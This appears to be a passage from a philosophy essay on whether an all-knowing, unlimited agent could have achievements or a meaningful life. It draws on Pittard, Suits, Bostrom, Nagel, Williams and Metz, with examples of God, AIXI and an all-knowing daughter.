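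An action might also be demanding because of what the person stands to lose, even if it takes no effort. Pittard tests this idea with the case of Winnie, whose emotions are temporarily numbed by medication. She can save a stranger from a train by pressing a button, but there is a 20 per cent chance that doing so will kill her. She feels no more concern for herself than for the stranger, so she presses it without any struggle. Pittard doubts that she deserves admiration, although she has accepted a serious risk. He concludes that effort matters in its own right and understands it as a struggle against inner resistance.

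On this account, even God might find something difficult. Pittard suggests that before creating the world, God may have had a strong desire not to create people who could hurt one another, because loving them would mean suffering with them. To create them, God would have had to overcome that desire, even though refusing would also have been reasonable, and his love for people would be an achievement. Pittard calls this plausible but does not say he believes it. The suggestion conflicts with the doctrine that God cannot suffer.

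The suggestion is more promising for an unlimited agent in general, because an agent's desires can conflict however much it knows. A woman who both longs for her father to move in and dreads it could know everything about their future together and still find it hard to say yes.

Someone could also reject Bradford's account of difficulty. Dunkle, in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, holds that the difficulty of a task depends on how hard others would have to work to compete. By that standard, an agent that effortlessly proved a famous conjecture would have achieved something great, since mathematicians had worked on it for decades. Bradford says that when a violinist plays a very hard piece effortlessly, that particular performance isn't an achievement. Pittard points out that the violinist must have practised for years. An agent that had slowly learned everything would also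 have years of learning behind it, but one that had always known everything would not.

Even if an all-knowing agent achieved less than people do, its life might be meaningful for other reasons. *Achievement, wellbeing, and value* (Bradford 2016) raises the possibility that achievement is valuable as meaning in life, but achievement needn't be the only source of meaning. *Giving your life meaning*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, does equate meaning with achieving one's aims freely and competently, but it doesn't mention difficulty. A daughter may find it easy to sit with her father every evening because she enjoys his company. That doesn't obviously make the evenings less meaningful than if she had to force herself.

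### Obstacles that an agent can remove

An agent whose life is too easy could make things harder for itself, as people often do. Bradford mentions people who bake their own bread or brew their own beer when they could easily buy something better. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs because they want to play golf.

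Suits's main character, the Grasshopper, imagines a Utopia where machines provide everything and all scientific questions have been answered. Two residents find this hard to bear. One wants to build houses, although anyone can get a house by asking, and the other wants to look for scientific truths that the computers already hold. The Grasshopper says that both can still do these things if they are willing to do them as games, like someone who works on a crossword and refuses to look at the solution.

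An unlimited agent with an ordinary body could still play golf, because knowing exactly how to swing a club doesn't get the ball into the hole. But to struggle over a crossword, it would have to make itself forget the answers. Suits's researcher can choose not to look up answers stored in a computer, but an all-knowing agent already has them in its mind. Similarly, a mother playing draughts with her six-year-old can lose on purpose, but she can't struggle to find a winning move she has already seen.

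This resembles an old paradox about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether an all-powerful being could make a stone too massive for it to move. Either answer seems to leave something the being cannot do. An agent that is all-knowing but not all-powerful avoids this paradox, because it could take a drug that made it forget. But it would then have a cognitive limit until the drug wore off, so any puzzle it solved in that time would be solved by a limited mind. A defender of the argument can fairly say that an agent cannot have achievements of this kind while it stays unlimited.

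A case described by Pittard, although he uses it for another purpose, suggests that an obstacle can also be real when the agent is able to remove it at any moment. Julius wants to train with a martial arts teacher, who will accept him only if he keeps his hands in ice water for three minutes. In one version, someone holds his hands down the whole time. In the other, they let go after two minutes, and he has to keep them in the water himself for the last minute. Pittard thinks Julius deserves more admiration in the second version, because it is harder to keep going when one is free to stop. Marathon runners are in the same position, since they could stop at any kilometre.

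Julius has a reason to put up with the pain, however, because he wants to train. An agent that invents an obstacle just to have something to do may have no reason to continue once the obstacle becomes unpleasant. Bostrom takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology can do everything better than people. Such a world threatens leisure as well as work. People might not bother to exercise, for example, if a pill could keep them just as fit.

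Bostrom distinguishes artificial purposes, which people adopt in order to have a purpose, from natural ones, which they have anyway. An artificial purpose can rule out shortcuts, so a helicopter doesn't help someone who aims to climb a mountain unaided. People could also use technology to give themselves a burning desire to reach the top, much as Taylor's gods gave Sisyphus an urge to push stones. They could still remove the desire but wouldn't want to, because they would then be less likely to reach the top.

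Whether this is enough for meaning depends on the theory. Taylor should accept that it is. Wolf would ask whether climbing the mountain was worth doing, and a desire that someone had installed that morning wouldn't make it worthwhile. Even Suits's Grasshopper worries that people in Utopia would come to think their lives worthless if they were only playing games, and would persuade themselves that their work was necessary.

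Natural purposes offer a better answer, and Bostrom thinks some would remain in his imagined world, partly because people want others to do certain things. Suppose a father wants his daughter to bake the cake for his eightieth birthday. A machine could make a better cake, but it wouldn't be the one he asked for. An all-knowing daughter would know exactly how her cake would turn out and still have just as good a reason to bake it. She wouldn't need to invent an obstacle or find baking difficult.

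### Stepping back from one's concerns

Thomas Nagel argued in "The Absurd" (1971) that human life is absurd because two points of view clash. People take their lives seriously, but they can also step back and see everything they are serious about as arbitrary, and they can't give up either view. An everyday situation, by contrast, is absurd when what someone is trying to do clashes with reality, as when a man declares his love on the phone and then realises that he is talking to a recording.

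In *A Hyporeflective Response to the Absurd*, Hamer (2026) contrasts Nagel's view of the absurd with that of Albert Camus. Camus thought the absurd comes from a clash between people, who demand meaning, and a world that does not provide it. Nagel thought the clash is within people, and that a mouse's life isn't absurd because a mouse can't see that it is only a mouse.

Like Nagel's mouse, AIXI can't step back from its reward, so unlimited computation doesn't by itself make a life absurd in Nagel's sense. But a self-conscious agent without cognitive limits might face absurdity more sharply than people do. A woman baking a cake may feel for a moment that nothing matters, but then the oven timer rings and she forgets the feeling. An agent with unlimited attention could bake the cake while staying fully aware of how doing so looks from a detached point of view.

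An unlimited agent would never forget anything or get distracted, so it couldn't use one of the remedies Hamer considers, which is to think about absurdity as little as possible. If life is absurd and nobody can do anything about it, dwelling on it may be as pointless as watching terrible news that one can't influence. Nagel objected that people can't consciously refuse to take up a point of view, since they would have to be aware of the view they were refusing. Hamer thinks people can do it indirectly, but he rejects the remedy because they might lose more than they gain.

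On the other hand, complete knowledge could remove the doubt that Nagel describes. People who step back from their concerns find that they can justify them only by relying on other concerns, which are open to the same doubt. Nagel compared this to scepticism about whether the world outside the mind exists. An all-knowing agent would know that the world exists, and if there were a fact about whether its father's happiness really mattered, it would know that too. If his happiness did matter, the agent's concern for it would not look arbitrary when the agent stepped back. If it didn't matter, or if there was no such fact, the agent would know this with a certainty that people lack. Depending on what is true about value, the agent's life might be more absurd than theirs or not absurd at all.

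According to Pomona College's notes for students, *Problems of Philosophy* (2023), Nagel saw two ways to escape absurdity. One is to give up self-consciousness and live like a mouse. The other is to give up one's individual life and identify completely with the wider point of view. Nagel found neither attractive. The second might tempt a mind that could see the whole universe at once, but a daughter who took it would lose any special concern for her father.

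He also didn't think absurdity was a reason for despair. If nothing matters, he remarked, then that doesn't matter either. Hamer replies that lacking cosmic importance may still matter a great deal to a person who wants to have it. The daughter could find her situation absurd and still go on baking a cake her father would enjoy.

### A life that never ends

Nagel didn't think living for ever would help, since a life that was absurd for seventy years would only go on being absurd. Bernard Williams thought it would make things worse. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who took an elixir of life and has stayed forty-two for three hundred years. She has become cold and bored with everything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

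Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give people a reason to go on living. A father's desire to see his daughter grow up gives him such a reason, while a desire to eat well for as long as one is alive does not. Williams argued that an endless life would use up categorical desires. If Elina's character stays the same, eventually everything that could happen to her and mean something to her will have happened. If her character changes so much that she has entirely new desires, it is unclear why she should care now whether they will be satisfied.

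According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that an immortal life needn't become boring. People keep returning to some pleasures, such as music and the company of friends, as long as they don't have too much at once. Other critics of immortality worry about repetition itself, or say that an endless life would lack the shape of a story. An immortal who forgot the past might avoid boredom, but some philosophers think this would be worse, like having dementia and telling the same stories over and over.

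All these arguments concern how long a life lasts and what sort of person lives it. Elina has an ordinary mind and doesn't know what the next century will bring. An all-knowing agent that lived for eighty years could die with most of its desires still strong, as many people do. Its case would be like Elina's only if knowing everything were like having done everything. An agent with Zagzebski's omnisubjectivity might come close to that, since it would have a perfect copy of every experience, and it might have little reason to travel for new ones. But a father who wants to know what it would be like to see his daughter grow up also wants to be there when she needs him, and foreseeing it can't satisfy that desire.

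### A God who could not have purposes

God is the oldest example of an all-knowing being, and many people have thought that human lives get their meaning from God's purposes. In *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, Metz (2000) argues that the best reason for thinking that only God can make human lives meaningful implies that God has no purposes.

The first step is to ask why meaning would require God. One answer is that human life would be an accident without God, but the laws of physics might have made human beings inevitable, and people might have been able to live indefinitely, like vampires. Another is that only God could give people a part in a plan for the whole universe, but people who could travel at close to the speed of light, as in *Star Trek*, could carry out enormous plans of their own. A third is that morality requires God, which many philosophers doubt.

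Metz concludes that the answer must lie in something only God could have. He rules out God's knowledge, power and goodness, because people have all three to some degree. That leaves four properties of the God of classical theism, who is outside time, never changes, has no parts and is infinite. People would gain meaning by directing their lives towards such a being.

The second step is that a being with these properties doesn't seem able to have purposes. Adopting a goal looks like an event, and events take time and involve change. God would presumably have one purpose for bees and a better one for people, but a being without parts can hardly have several purposes. An infinite being also seems unable to have one purpose rather than another, because, as Metz quotes Nozick, "to be one way and not another is to have limits". If both steps are right, people can't make their lives meaningful by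 carrying out God's purposes, although they might still do so by worshipping God.

Metz isn't certain that the objection succeeds. He suggests that its opponents might find an answer in Thomas Aquinas, for whom God's knowing and willing may be the same thing. They could also reject the first step, perhaps by arguing that morality does depend on God. Metz's argument doesn't affect the weaker view, which many religious philosophers now hold, that lives can have some meaning without God but would have more with him.

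His argument about human lives also has consequences for God's life. A God outside time couldn't pursue a goal, overcome an obstacle or make progress, so his life would not be meaningful on any theory that requires these things. He also couldn't find meaning by directing his life towards a superior being, or by connecting with something beyond his limits. Nozick once held that the search for ever wider sources of meaning could end only in something unlimited, which would not need to get its meaning from anything else. On that view, God's existence needs no further source of meaning.

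These difficulties come from being timeless, changeless, simple and infinite, not from having complete knowledge. An agent that merely lacked cognitive limits could exist in time, change, have parts and be finite. It could have purposes, and so could a God who lived forever within time.

Metz mentions that God might have created the world partly to make his own existence more meaningful. He also explains how a being with unlimited power could have a purpose that it might fail to achieve. If God wants people to choose freely to act well, he has to depend on them, because a forced choice wouldn't be free. An all-knowing daughter who wanted her father to forgive his brother would be in a similar position. She might know exactly what to say to each of them and when, but only her father could do the forgiving.
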